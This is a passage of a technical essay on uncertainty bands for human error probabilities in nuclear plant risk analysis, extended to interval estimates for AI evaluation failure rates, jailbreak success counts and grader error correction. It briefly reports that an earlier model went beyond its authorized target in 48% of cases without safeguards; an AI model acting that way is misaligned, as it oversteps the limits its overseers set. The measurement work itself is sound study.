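Multiplying three or four HEPs can produce a tiny probability, even with some allowance for dependence. The NRC suggested in 2005 that the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident path should not fall below about .00001 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. It argued that analysts could hardly rule out rare events that disable the whole response, such as a heart attack.

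Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) report in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that later guidance repeated this suggestion, sometimes with a lower minimum of .000001, and that many analysts took it as an absolute limit. They find no particular technical basis for either number, but they see good reasons for some minimum. Methods for assessing dependence vary widely in quality, and none covers everything that can cause a crew to fail, such as a poor safety culture or a series of distractions. Presley and colleagues also cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that were not important individually.

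Their main objection is that a minimum can count one cause twice. Suppose two accident paths start with the same fault and share two human errors, but differ in the third. If each path is assigned a minimum human error probability of .00001, the two together total .00002. But if that minimum represents the chance of a heart attack, a single heart attack would cause the errors in both paths, and the correct total is .00001. A minimum also gives the same probability to a path with two or three chances to recover as to one with four or five, which distorts the ranking of risks that plants use to plan training.

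Presley and colleagues would leave the minimum out of the main model and apply it in a separate run. If the result comes close to a regulatory limit, the analyst examines the paths responsible and explains whether procedures, staffing and time would prevent a common failure. This seems the better use of a number with so little evidence behind it, as long as the main model treats dependence and shared estimates properly.

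Using the same estimate for several errors can affect their joint probability more than the NRC's minimum does. Three errors with a median of .003 and an EF of 10 have a joint mean of .0000005 if their estimates are independent. If they share one estimate, the joint mean is about .0001, ten times the NRC's minimum, even when values above 1 are counted as 1. With an EF of 3, sharing gives only .0000002. Because the correlation's effect depends on the width of the uncertainty band, a fixed minimum cannot substitute for the correlation.

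### Human error in the Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400, later tested its results with two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979), they raised and lowered the failure probabilities of safety systems and of broad classes of failure, including human error, then recalculated the probability of a core melt and the expected deaths and property damage.

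Cutting the failure probability of a system or class by a factor of up to 100 lowered the public risk by less than a factor of two. This was probably because the risk was spread over many contributors, none of which supplied much more than half. Parkinson and colleagues still saw possible benefits in reducing human error rates. They thought there was more to gain from checking that the most sensitive systems met the failure rates assumed in WASH-1400 than from modifying existing reactors. Two electric utilities paid for the work and had an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If human error supplies 30% of the risk, eliminating it lowers the total by 30%. If the true error rates are ten times the estimates, which is the edge of a band with an EF of 10, the total rises to 3.7 times its original value.

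Parkinson and colleagues also widened the error factors of the safety systems while keeping their medians fixed. Both the median and the spread of the public risk rose. The same happens with the 100 independent faults. The median of their total is about 1.2 times the sum of their medians when each fault has an EF of 3, and about 2.5 times when each has an EF of 10.

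## Whether the ranges contain the error rates observed

A band from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true HEP about nine times in ten. Anyone who knows the true rates for many tasks can check this by computing the coverage, which is the share of those rates that fall inside their bands.

### Wrong width and wrong centre

Coverage can be low because the bands are too narrow or because the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Suppose an analyst gives every HEP an EF of 3. If the estimates are right on average but scatter as widely as an EF of 10 implies, only 57% of the true rates fall inside the bands and the misses divide evenly between the two ends, so the analyst should widen the bands. If the scatter does match an EF of 3 but every estimate is three times too low, 50% fall inside and nearly all the misses lie above the upper bound. The analyst should then triple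 the estimates, because wider bands would improve the coverage but leave every median three times too low.

Validation studies often use a simpler score. Barry Kirwan's tests of THERP, HEART and JHEDI in 1996–97 counted the estimates that came within a factor of 3, or of 10, of a known error rate. Such a count ignores the uncertainty range given with each estimate, but it still implies a range width. The table gives the shares expected if the estimates are unbiased and their errors are lognormal.

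| Error factor that describes the real errors | Estimates within a factor of 3 | Estimates within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | more than 99% |
| 5 | 74% | 98% |
| 10 | 57% | 90% |
| 30 | 40% | 73% |

If 90% of a method's estimates come within a factor of 10 of the observed error rates, an EF of 10 is justified. THERP's usual EF of 3 for routine tasks requires 90% of estimates to come within a factor of 3, which is a demanding standard for numbers that rest mostly on judgment.

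### Nineteen reactor instructors

Known error rates are scarce, so some studies compare one set of estimates with another. The NRC paid for one such study, *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (1984), in which Comer, Seaver and colleagues recruited 19 certified instructors for boiling water reactors, who averaged 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. They chose instructors because these people had watched many crews respond to simulated accidents.

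Each instructor estimated HEPs for 35 tasks, with lower and upper bounds to cover conditions from very good to very poor. Comer and colleagues took geometric means of the answers. For 20 of the tasks, which involved single components or controls, they could compare the results with the 1983 handbook. For four of those 20, they also had error rates from a simulator study.

The instructors' bands were wider than the handbook's on at least 15 of the 20 tasks. The median ratio of upper to lower bound was 50 for the instructors and 10 for the handbook, or error factors of about 7 and 3. Comer and colleagues saw the extra width as a good sign, since experts often make their ranges too narrow. The extra width is also a reason to doubt the handbook's narrower bands, because the instructors had probably seen more crews make these errors than anyone else available.

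Of the handbook's 20 HEPs, 17 (85%) fell inside the instructors' bands, as did the simulator rates for three of the four tasks. These shares are consistent with 90% coverage, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Even if the tasks are independent, 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 66% to 96%. With four tasks, bands with exactly 90% coverage would miss at least one rate about a third of the time.

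The misses, three handbook HEPs and one simulator rate, were all above the upper bound. If the bands were right, three or more of 20 tasks would land above them only about 8% of the time, so the instructors may have centred their estimates too low. The handbook's HEPs could equally be too high, since they are also judgments. Comer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how well anybody's estimates predicted actual errors, because no one had counted those errors.

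The instructors were less sure of their bounds than of anything else they were asked about. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree), their answers averaged 3.9 on whether the bounds were easy to estimate and 3.5 on whether they were accurate. Many of the ratios of upper to lower bound were also similar, mostly between 50 and 100. Comer and colleagues suspected that some instructors had multiplied and divided each estimate by a fixed number, but could not tell whether they had. They suggested asking for the bounds on a separate occasion, before the estimates, or asking people to imagine the worst conditions for each task.

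### Differences between analysts

In a benchmark exercise, such as the one organised from Ispra in Italy in the 1980s, several teams analyse the same task. Comparing their estimates can reveal poor coverage even if nobody knows the true rate. Suppose two teams each give an EF of 3 and their estimates differ by more than a factor of 9. Their bands do not overlap, so at least one misses the true HEP, and coverage across the two teams is at most 50% for that task.

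Comer and colleagues obtained several answers to one question from the same people, though they did not run a benchmark. Besides estimating HEPs directly, the instructors compared tasks in pairs, saying which was more likely to go wrong. Comer and colleagues used a statistical procedure to turn these choices into positions on a scale, then used reference tasks with known HEPs to convert the positions into probabilities, much as SLIM does. They tried reference HEPs from three sources (the instructors' direct estimates, the handbook and the simulator), with either two or four reference tasks each time.

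| Source of the reference HEPs | Reference tasks | HEP for task 1 | HEP for task 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' estimates | 2 | .003 | .000002 |
| Instructors' estimates | 4 | .006 | .000006 |
| Handbook | 2 | .03 | .0001 |
| Handbook | 4 | .007 | .00006 |
| Simulator | 2 | .007 | .0002 |
| Simulator | 4 | .003 | .0008 |

Every row uses the same judgments, but the HEP varies by a factor of 10 for task 1 and 400 for task 14. Even with an EF of 10, the range around the lowest figure for task 14 (.0000002 to .00002) would lie entirely below the range around the highest (.00008 to .008). Task 14 is an extreme case, partly because it was itself a reference task and the instructors had rated it as almost impossible to get wrong. For most tasks, the results from four references were closer together than the results from two.

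The instructors agreed only moderately about which tasks were riskier. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored about .4 for their direct estimates and between .34 and .41 for the bounds. Averaging 19 people's answers hides much of this disagreement. A plant's risk assessment may rest on the judgment of one or two analysts, and the EF from a handbook does not explicitly account for differences between analysts.

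### Simulator crews

Researchers can count real errors in a simulator. Two projects, the International and US HRA Empirical Studies, asked analysts to predict how crews would perform in simulated accidents and compared the predictions with what the crews did. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) describes large differences between crews. Crews worked through the procedures at different speeds and took different paths through them, and some used different procedures. The reasons included how crew members communicated, how urgent they thought the situation was and how willing they were to act on their own knowledge.

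Few crews can take part in such a study, because each needs a full simulator, trained staff and several hours. One set of results that Greco and colleagues reanalysed, from the US study and the Halden project, averages four observations for each combination of conditions. If none of four crews fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the HEP is .53. If one fails, the 90% interval runs from .013 to .75.

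With so few crews, a study can only reveal estimates that are far too low. Suppose THERP gives an HEP of .003 with a band from .001 to .009. Four crews in a row would succeed 99% of the time if the HEP were .003, 81% of the time if it were .05 and 66% of the time if it were .1. Four successes are therefore almost no evidence about whether the band is right. One failure would be much more informative, since the chance of at least one in four attempts is under 4% even at the upper bound of .009. Ruling out an HEP above .009 would take about 330 attempts without a failure, and ruling out one below .001 would take more.

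If no crew fails an easy task, predictions of .0001 and .05 both score well, although they differ by a factor of 500. Comparing predictions with observed error rates is therefore most useful for difficult tasks, where several crews fail. These tasks have the highest HEPs, for which the handbook had the weakest evidence and relied most on judgment. A method that does well on them has still not been tested on the routine errors that fill most of THERP's tables.

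Larger collections now exist, including 10,000 observations analysed using HuREX, a framework for recording errors in simulator training. These divide into many categories, some of them small. In one category, moving from step to step of a procedure, crews made no errors in 30 observations. The first analysis of these data added one imaginary failure as a precaution. With the Jeffreys prior, the added failure triples the mean HEP, from .016 to .048. Anyone who compares a THERP entry with the published .048 should know that no crew made the error.

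### Variation between crews and plants

Most analyses of simulator data add up the failures and attempts in a category and estimate a single HEP. Greco and colleagues argue that this makes the uncertainty range too narrow for a risk assessment. In a hypothetical example, crews must diagnose a fault while one instrument contradicts the others. They fail in 3 of 50 attempts with a ruptured steam generator tube and 7 of 50 with a small leak, or 10 of 100 overall. Plants also differ in their alarms, procedures and training, and crews differ in how they solve problems. Pooling the data gives the average HEP, but a risk analyst needs the HEP for one accident at one plant.

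Greco and colleagues' model uses one lognormal to describe how the HEP varies between plants and scenarios in the same category, and a second to describe how it varies between crews on the same task. The method then uses the recorded successes and failures to infer the centre and the combined spread.

Greco and colleagues tested the model on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. In one case the HEP varied between crews with a median of .05 and an EF of 2, and in the other with a median of .005 and an EF of 3. The fourth column of the table is the share of crews whose own HEP lies inside the pooled band, calculated here from their published bands.

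| True distribution | Attempts | EF from pooled data | Crews inside the pooled band | EF from the variability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median .05, EF 2 | 200 | 1.6 | 75% | 6.4 |
| | 500 | 1.4 | 53% | 4.5 |
| | 1,000 | 1.2 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Median .005, EF 3 | 200 | 3.1 | 89% | 10.2 |
| | 500 | 2.5 | 84% | 7.2 |
| | 1,000 | 1.8 | 55% | 6.1 |

As the data grow, the pooled band contains the HEPs of fewer crews, because it narrows around the average HEP while the differences between crews remain. With 1,000 attempts and a true EF of 2, a band labelled 90% contains the HEP of about one crew in three. The band is safe to use for the average over all crews, which it estimates correctly, but anyone who uses it for one plant or one crew will be overconfident.

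The variability model instead overestimated the EF in every test, and after 1,000 attempts its EF was still 3.6 when the true value was 2. On real simulator records of crews under high stress with barely enough time, its EFs were up to 3.7 times those from pooling. They were about 2.8 times as large for directing the operation of equipment, a category with far more data.

It is hard to say how much of this extra width is real. In the artificial tests each crew attempted the task once, and a single success or failure cannot show how much crews differ. On average, one attempt in twenty fails whether every crew fails 5% of the time or half the crews fail 1% of the time and half fail 9%. Greco and colleagues note that one attempt per crew gives the least possible information about variation. The fitted widths must therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Several attempts by the same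 crew, or many crews facing the same scenario, would give stronger evidence.

With that caveat, the model's EFs in the table run from 3.6 to 10.2, almost the same range as the handbook's 3 to 10. But they include only two of the five sources of uncertainty that Greco and colleagues list, differences between crews and differences between the situations in one category. They leave out disagreement over how to rate the PSFs, limitations of the HRA method itself and the lack of data on rare accidents. A THERP band is supposed to cover most of these as well. On this evidence, an EF of 3 looks narrow for an HEP applied to a particular plant.

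A band that is too narrow also makes an analyst slow to notice that a plant differs from the average. In another hypothetical case, an analyst starts with an estimate based on 200 attempts elsewhere and then observes ten of the plant's own crews. If two fail, the pooled estimate rises from .055 to .058, while the estimate that allows for variation between plants rises from .052 to .093. If none fails, the pooled estimate barely changes, while the other falls to .038.

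Greco and colleagues regard an EF of 10 as too wide to be of much practical use and aim for about 5, but the usefulness of a narrower range is no evidence that the uncertainty is that small. In their simulations, reaching an EF near 5 took around 300 attempts when the median HEP was .05. When the median was .005, the EF was still near 6 after about 1,000 attempts. Below an HEP of .001, the method would need more than 10,000 attempts, which they call impracticable. Good prior information about the centre and spread can reduce the number needed to 50 for a median of .05, but an analyst who starts with the wrong centre can be badly misled.

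### The Lewis committee

In July 1977 the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis, with members who held a wide range of views on nuclear safety, to review WASH-1400. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the use of fault trees and event trees but concluded that WASH-1400's error bounds were "greatly understated". The group cited too little data, the lack of a good way to quantify failures with a common cause, and statistical methods that it considered questionable or wrong. WASH-1400 had also carried uncertainty through its calculations inconsistently.

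The committee judged the ranges too narrow but did not decide whether their centres were too high or too low. The accident probabilities might be too high because, among other reasons, the study did not give operators credit for improvising during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant. They might be too low because, for example, the study missed some accident paths. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. He also believed that Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the study, agreed that it had understated the uncertainty.

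The committee could not say by how much. It had no count of accidents to compare with the bands, so it judged them by the quality of the methods. It also faulted the peer review of WASH-1400. According to the NRC's summary of the findings, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent criticism. That was a serious weakness because no one could test the bands, which left expert review as almost the only check on them.

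Science Applications, a contractor to EPRI, gave the industry's reply in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann and Kelly, 1979). Erdmann and Kelly agreed that the uncertainty in accident probabilities was larger than the factor of 5 either way stated in WASH-1400, but thought the centre of the range was too high. Readers can reconstruct their revision from the factors they list.

1. They lowered the median probability of a core melt by a factor of 2 for the industry's growing experience, 3 for the behaviour of operators, and 2 for their view of steam explosions and the location of pipe breaks. Together these make 12.
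2. They added an uncertainty of a factor of 3 for applying results from two plants to 100, and 10 for inconsistencies in the analysis. Combining these as independent lognormals gives about 13.
3. Combining 13 with the original 5 in the same way gives a total of about 20.

If the old median is 1, the old band runs from 0.2 to 5, and the new band runs from 0.004 to 1.7 around a median of 0.083. The ratio between the bounds is much larger in the new band, but its upper bound is a third of the old one.

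A regulator who uses means would see a smaller improvement. The mean is 1.61 times the median at an EF of 5 and 5.2 times the median at an EF of 20. When the median falls by a factor of 12, the mean falls from 1.61 to 0.44 times the original median, a factor of only 3.7. The abstract of Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* describes the mean as 12 times too high, but a lognormal whose EF rises from 5 to 20 cannot have both its median and its mean reduced by a factor of 12.

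The contractor's numbers were also judgments, and the group was hardly independent, since most of its original staff had worked on WASH-1400 and the electricity industry paid for the review. Erdmann and Kelly also tentatively concluded, from the dates when reactors were due to enter service, that WASH-1400 could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. Both sides still agreed that the original bands were too narrow. They disagreed about where to put the centre, and 27 items assessed mostly by judgment were not enough to settle this.

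### Why experts' ranges tend to be too narrow

Before the study with the instructors, the NRC had commissioned a review of how well experts judge probabilities, *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982), which found large differences between fields. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, though the prices they were predicting are close to random. Nurses did well at estimating the distributions of familiar quantities such as blood pressure. Weather forecasters did best, and in two studies their stated chances of rain differed from the actual frequencies by an average of .028 to .044.

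Forecasters get an answer every day, and their employers score them on it. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If the true chance is p and the forecast is r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

A lower score is better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the chance they believe. Saying 50% when the true chance is 70% raises the expected score by (0.2)², or 0.04, per forecast, which adds up quickly. An HRA analyst who gives .009 for an error with a true rate of .003 raises it by only .000036, about a thousand times less. Even if somebody did score HRA analysts, telling a good one from a bad one would take an enormous number of recorded tasks.

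Skill does not transfer well either, as meteorologists performed more like other experts outside their routine forecasts. Seaver and Stillwell (1983), in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, warn that many ways of asking for probabilities work badly for very small ones, because people respond too little to the difference between, say, one in ten thousand and one in a million. They also report that doctors tend to overestimate the probability of events with severe consequences. Analysts who do the same would set the HEPs for the most dangerous errors too high, and widening the band would not correct the bias.

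These findings mostly concern the probability of a single event, such as rain tomorrow. Setting an uncertainty band is harder, because the expert must give a range for a rate they may never see. Stillwell and colleagues' review therefore supports the modest conclusion that experts can judge frequencies well when they see them often and learn the results, and HRA analysts rarely do either. Experts in general tend to set their ranges too narrow, and there is little reason to expect analysts who lack feedback to do better.

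### The defence that the bands are for ranking

A defender of the handbook can reply that it presents the bands as judgments, and that HEPs are mainly for ranking tasks and rough comparison. Lewis and colleagues supported this use for risk assessment in general, recommending it for directing research and inspection to the largest risks. They advised against calculating absolute probabilities for a subsystem unless good data exist and analysts can quantify the uncertainty. Without good data, they wanted analysts to state the limits of what they knew and not be pressed to quantify more than bounds.

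Rankings are much less sensitive to error. If every HEP is five times too low, the order of the tasks does not change. Independent errors can change the order, but rarely do when the estimates are far apart. If two tasks have medians of .003 and .01 and both have an EF of 3, there is a 10% chance that the first is actually riskier. If both have an EF of 10, the chance is 27%. For medians a hundredfold apart, it is only 1% even with an EF of 10. The correlation between the instructors' estimates and the handbook's, both on a log scale, was .68 over the 20 tasks. That is good enough for a rough ranking, although the instructors' estimates explain less than half of the variation between tasks.

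A bias shared by all HEPs does not cancel when human errors are ranked against equipment failures, because it does not affect the equipment figures. In the earlier fault tree, a pump breaks down with probability .001 and somebody leaves its valve shut with probability .003, so the valve looks like the better place to spend money. If HEPs in general were five times too high, the true probability of the valve error would be .0006, and the pump would rank first.

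The defence fails when a regulator compares a total with a numerical limit. The NRC does this with mean frequencies, which depend on both the centre and the width of the distribution. If the handbook's EF of 3 should be 10, the mean probability of two errors both occurring rises about twentyfold when they share one estimate. A utility can therefore use THERP's bands to decide which valve procedure to improve first, but it has no good grounds for relying on them to show that a plant's risk is under one in 10,000 a year.

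## What repeated trials say about an AI system's failure rate

Unlike analysts of reactor crews, AI developers can run a model on test tasks as many times as their budget allows and count the failures. An evaluation needs a set of tasks, one or more runs on each, and a grader that marks each run as a success or failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs.

OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorized to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards.

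A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because its output is partly random. The tasks are also only a sample, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A developer wants the average failure rate over that population. Whether the population resembles real use is a separate problem.

### Intervals for a rare failure

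Suppose a model attempts 1,000 different tasks once each and fails three, an observed rate of .003. The simplest sampling interval is the Wald interval:

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.645 for a 90% interval or 1.96 for a 95% one. The interval works badly for rare failures. With three failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval starts below zero. With no failures, it runs from zero to zero, which would imply certainty that the model can never fail.

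Statisticians have better methods. The Wilson interval contains every true rate r for which the observed rate in n runs lies within z standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated from r itself as √(r(1 − r)/n). The Jeffreys interval updates the Jeffreys prior with the counts, so for x failures in n runs its limits are percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters x + 0.5 and n − x + 0.5. The lower limit of the exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance.

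| 90% interval for 3 failures in 1,000 runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | .0002 | .0058 |
| Wilson | .0012 | .0075 |
| Jeffreys | .0011 | .0070 |
| Exact | .0008 | .0077 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested how often 95% intervals from these methods contained the true pass rate. The simulated evaluations had 15 to 100 pass/fail results each, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%.

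| Method | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 results | Lowest coverage in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Exact | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The bootstrap randomly redraws from the observed results and measures how much the average changes. It fails for the same reason as the Wald interval. If the true failure rate is 2%, then 74% of evaluations with 15 runs contain no failures, and redrawing from 15 passes always gives 15 passes. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 results. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but the interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

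Evaluations with more complicated scores may need far more data. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested intervals on 24 real medical imaging tasks. The number of cases needed for reliable coverage ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending partly on the performance measure.

### When a model never fails

If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small r, (1 − r)ⁿ is close to exp(−rn), so

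r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with a rate as high as 0.3%. To show that a model fails less often than 0.003, the handbook's figure for picking the wrong control, a developer needs about 1,000 runs without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million.

In OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their authorised target, GPT-6 Astra went beyond it in 0% of cases. The sentence comparing this with the earlier model's 48% does not give the number of cases. A rate that rounds to 48% could come from as few as 21 cases, with 10 failures. If Astra also had 21 cases, the upper limit on its rate is 13%. If it had 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor in either case, but a company planning to give it thousands of tasks would want to know which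 limit applies.

If the trials produce no failures, the estimate has no error factor because the lower limit of the failure rate is zero. For a risk calculation, an analyst can use the Jeffreys distribution instead. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it has a mean of .0005 and a 95th percentile of .0019.

### From failure counts to error factors

When failures are rare and independent, the number observed follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 90% limits on the expected count depend only on the number observed. Dividing both limits by the number of runs gives the limits on the failure rate, so the number of runs cancels out of their ratio. The error factor (EF) is the square root of that ratio, so three failures in a thousand runs give the same EF as three in a million.

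| Failures observed | Exact 90% limits on the expected count | EF, exact | EF, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 4.7 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.82 to 7.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 to 10.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 17.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 21.6 to 40.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 84.1 to 118.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The choice of method matters only when there are few failures. A single failure gives an EF of about 10 by the exact method and about 5 by the Jeffreys method, mainly because the exact lower limit is so close to zero. That limit is about one-twentieth of the observed rate, while the exact upper limit is less than 5 times that rate, so a lognormal fitted to the two limits has a median of about half the observed rate.

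The table also shows how much knowledge a THERP band implies. An EF of 3 around .003 is as narrow as the band you would get from watching a thousand operators reach for the control and seeing three pick the wrong one. An EF of 10 corresponds to one observed error, and an EF of 5 to fewer than two. These counts understate the knowledge implied, because the THERP band also includes differences between workers. Removing those differences shrinks an EF of 3 to 2.3, which would take about five observed errors. An EF of 3 therefore needs judgment as good as a count of three to five errors in the right kind of plant.

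Estimating a low failure rate precisely takes many runs of an AI system. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 100,000 runs to see ten failures and bring the EF below 2.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

These calculations assume that runs are independent. Ten runs on the same task are not, because a task that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. Miller advised developers to group related results into clusters and calculate a clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already used. In his formula, s is the score of a run (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), p is the overall failure rate and n is the number of runs:

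clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j in the same cluster. The second term is close to zero when failures are scattered at random, because positive and negative products roughly cancel, and large when failures bunch together.

Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks ten times each and counts 30 failures, a rate of 3%. Six of the tasks failed five times each and the other 94 never failed.

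1. A failure deviates from the overall rate by 1 − .03 = .97, and a pass by −.03. The squared deviations of all 1,000 runs sum to 30 × .97² + 970 × .03² = 29.1. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives an ordinary standard error of .0054.
2. In one failing task, the deviations sum to 5 × .97 − 5 × .03 = 4.7. The products of all pairs equal the square of this sum minus the squared deviations, or 22.09 − 4.71 = 17.38.
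3. For a task that never failed, the same calculation gives .09 − .009 = .081.
4. The pairs contribute 6 × 17.38 + 94 × .081 = 111.9 in total. The clustered standard error is √(29.1 + 111.9)/1,000, or .0119.

The clustered standard error is 2.2 times the ordinary one, which widens the 90% interval from 2.1–3.9% to 1.0–5.0%. The error factor also increases, since thirty independent failures would give an EF of 1.4 but six would give 2.1. For an evaluation like this, the number of failing tasks is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of failing runs.

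Related questions cause the same problem. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the related questions share | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage to read | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One mathematics problem in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage to read | 1.10 |

For MGSM, the ratio means that 2,500 questions give only about as much information as 700 independent ones. The effect is small for RACE-H, so a developer has to calculate it for each benchmark. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies the same correction to repeated runs. Its description links the threefold gap to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller measured that gap on different questions about the same passage. Repeated runs could be more or less alike than those questions.

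Additional runs on the same tasks still make the estimate more precise. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller finds that two runs per question instead of one cut the variance of the average score by a third, and six runs cut it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In the worked example, 1,000 different tasks run once each would have given a standard error of about .0054 with the same total number of runs as 100 tasks run ten times.

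Some developers might instead lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this because it measures a different system. In one of his examples, the average score is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at a temperature of zero. The measured failure rate drops from 33% to 25%, but people who use the normal setting still see 33%.

An evaluator can also combine repeated runs into one result per task. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On most of their benchmarks, they counted an attack as successful if any of five responses complied. This is reasonable for an attacker who can try again, but it is not a rate per run. With an average failure rate of 10% per run, 41% of attacks succeed within five tries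 if runs fail independently, but only 10% succeed if one prompt in ten always works and the others never do.

### Errors by the grader

People rarely have time to read every run, so many evaluators use a second language model as the grader. It will miss some failures and flag some clean runs. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ,

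measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the true failure rate θ is .003, sensitivity is .9 and specificity is .99. The measured rate is .0027 + .00997, or about .0127, which is about four times the true rate. About four in five of the flags are false. More runs would narrow the interval, but it would still center near .0127.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this by solving the equation for θ, a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

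θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of runs marked by both people and the grader. Lee and colleagues simulated evaluations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items and a grader that was right on 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other. Intervals calculated from the grader's raw marks almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of grader error cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders tested on those votes was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human marks alone.

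Rare failures make the correction harder. The variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the measured rate, q₀ the specificity, q₁ the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of clean and failing runs in the calibration set. When θ is small, the term with m₀ matters most. With 1,000 test runs and 200 clean calibration runs, the example has a standard error of about .009, three times the failure rate itself.

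People could instead read just the flagged runs, about 13 of the 1,000, to remove the false alarms. But they would also have to check runs the grader passed for missed failures. If they read 300 of these and find no failures, then by the zero-failure rule the missed rate could still be as high as 1%, more than three times the rate they are trying to measure.

Prediction-powered inference, a more recent alternative, takes the grader's average over a large set of runs and adds the average gap between human and grader marks on a smaller set that people also marked. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) applied it to R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked about 52.5% of the conversations as a security risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimate as the grader was about 13 points off. A 95% interval based only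 on the grader's marks for all 568 conversations extends only 4 points either side, so it would miss the experts' figure.

In the simulations, the corrected intervals kept their 90% coverage however poor the grader was, and a good grader made them narrower. With a correlation of 0.9 between human and grader marks, 500 human marks and 1,000 grader marks gave about as much precision as 1,100 human marks alone. With a correlation of 0.1, the grader added almost no precision.

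*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for a grader with sensitivity and specificity of .6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the best prediction-powered methods. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test. This mismatch is likely when failures are rare, because an evaluator has to collect extra examples of them to measure sensitivity.

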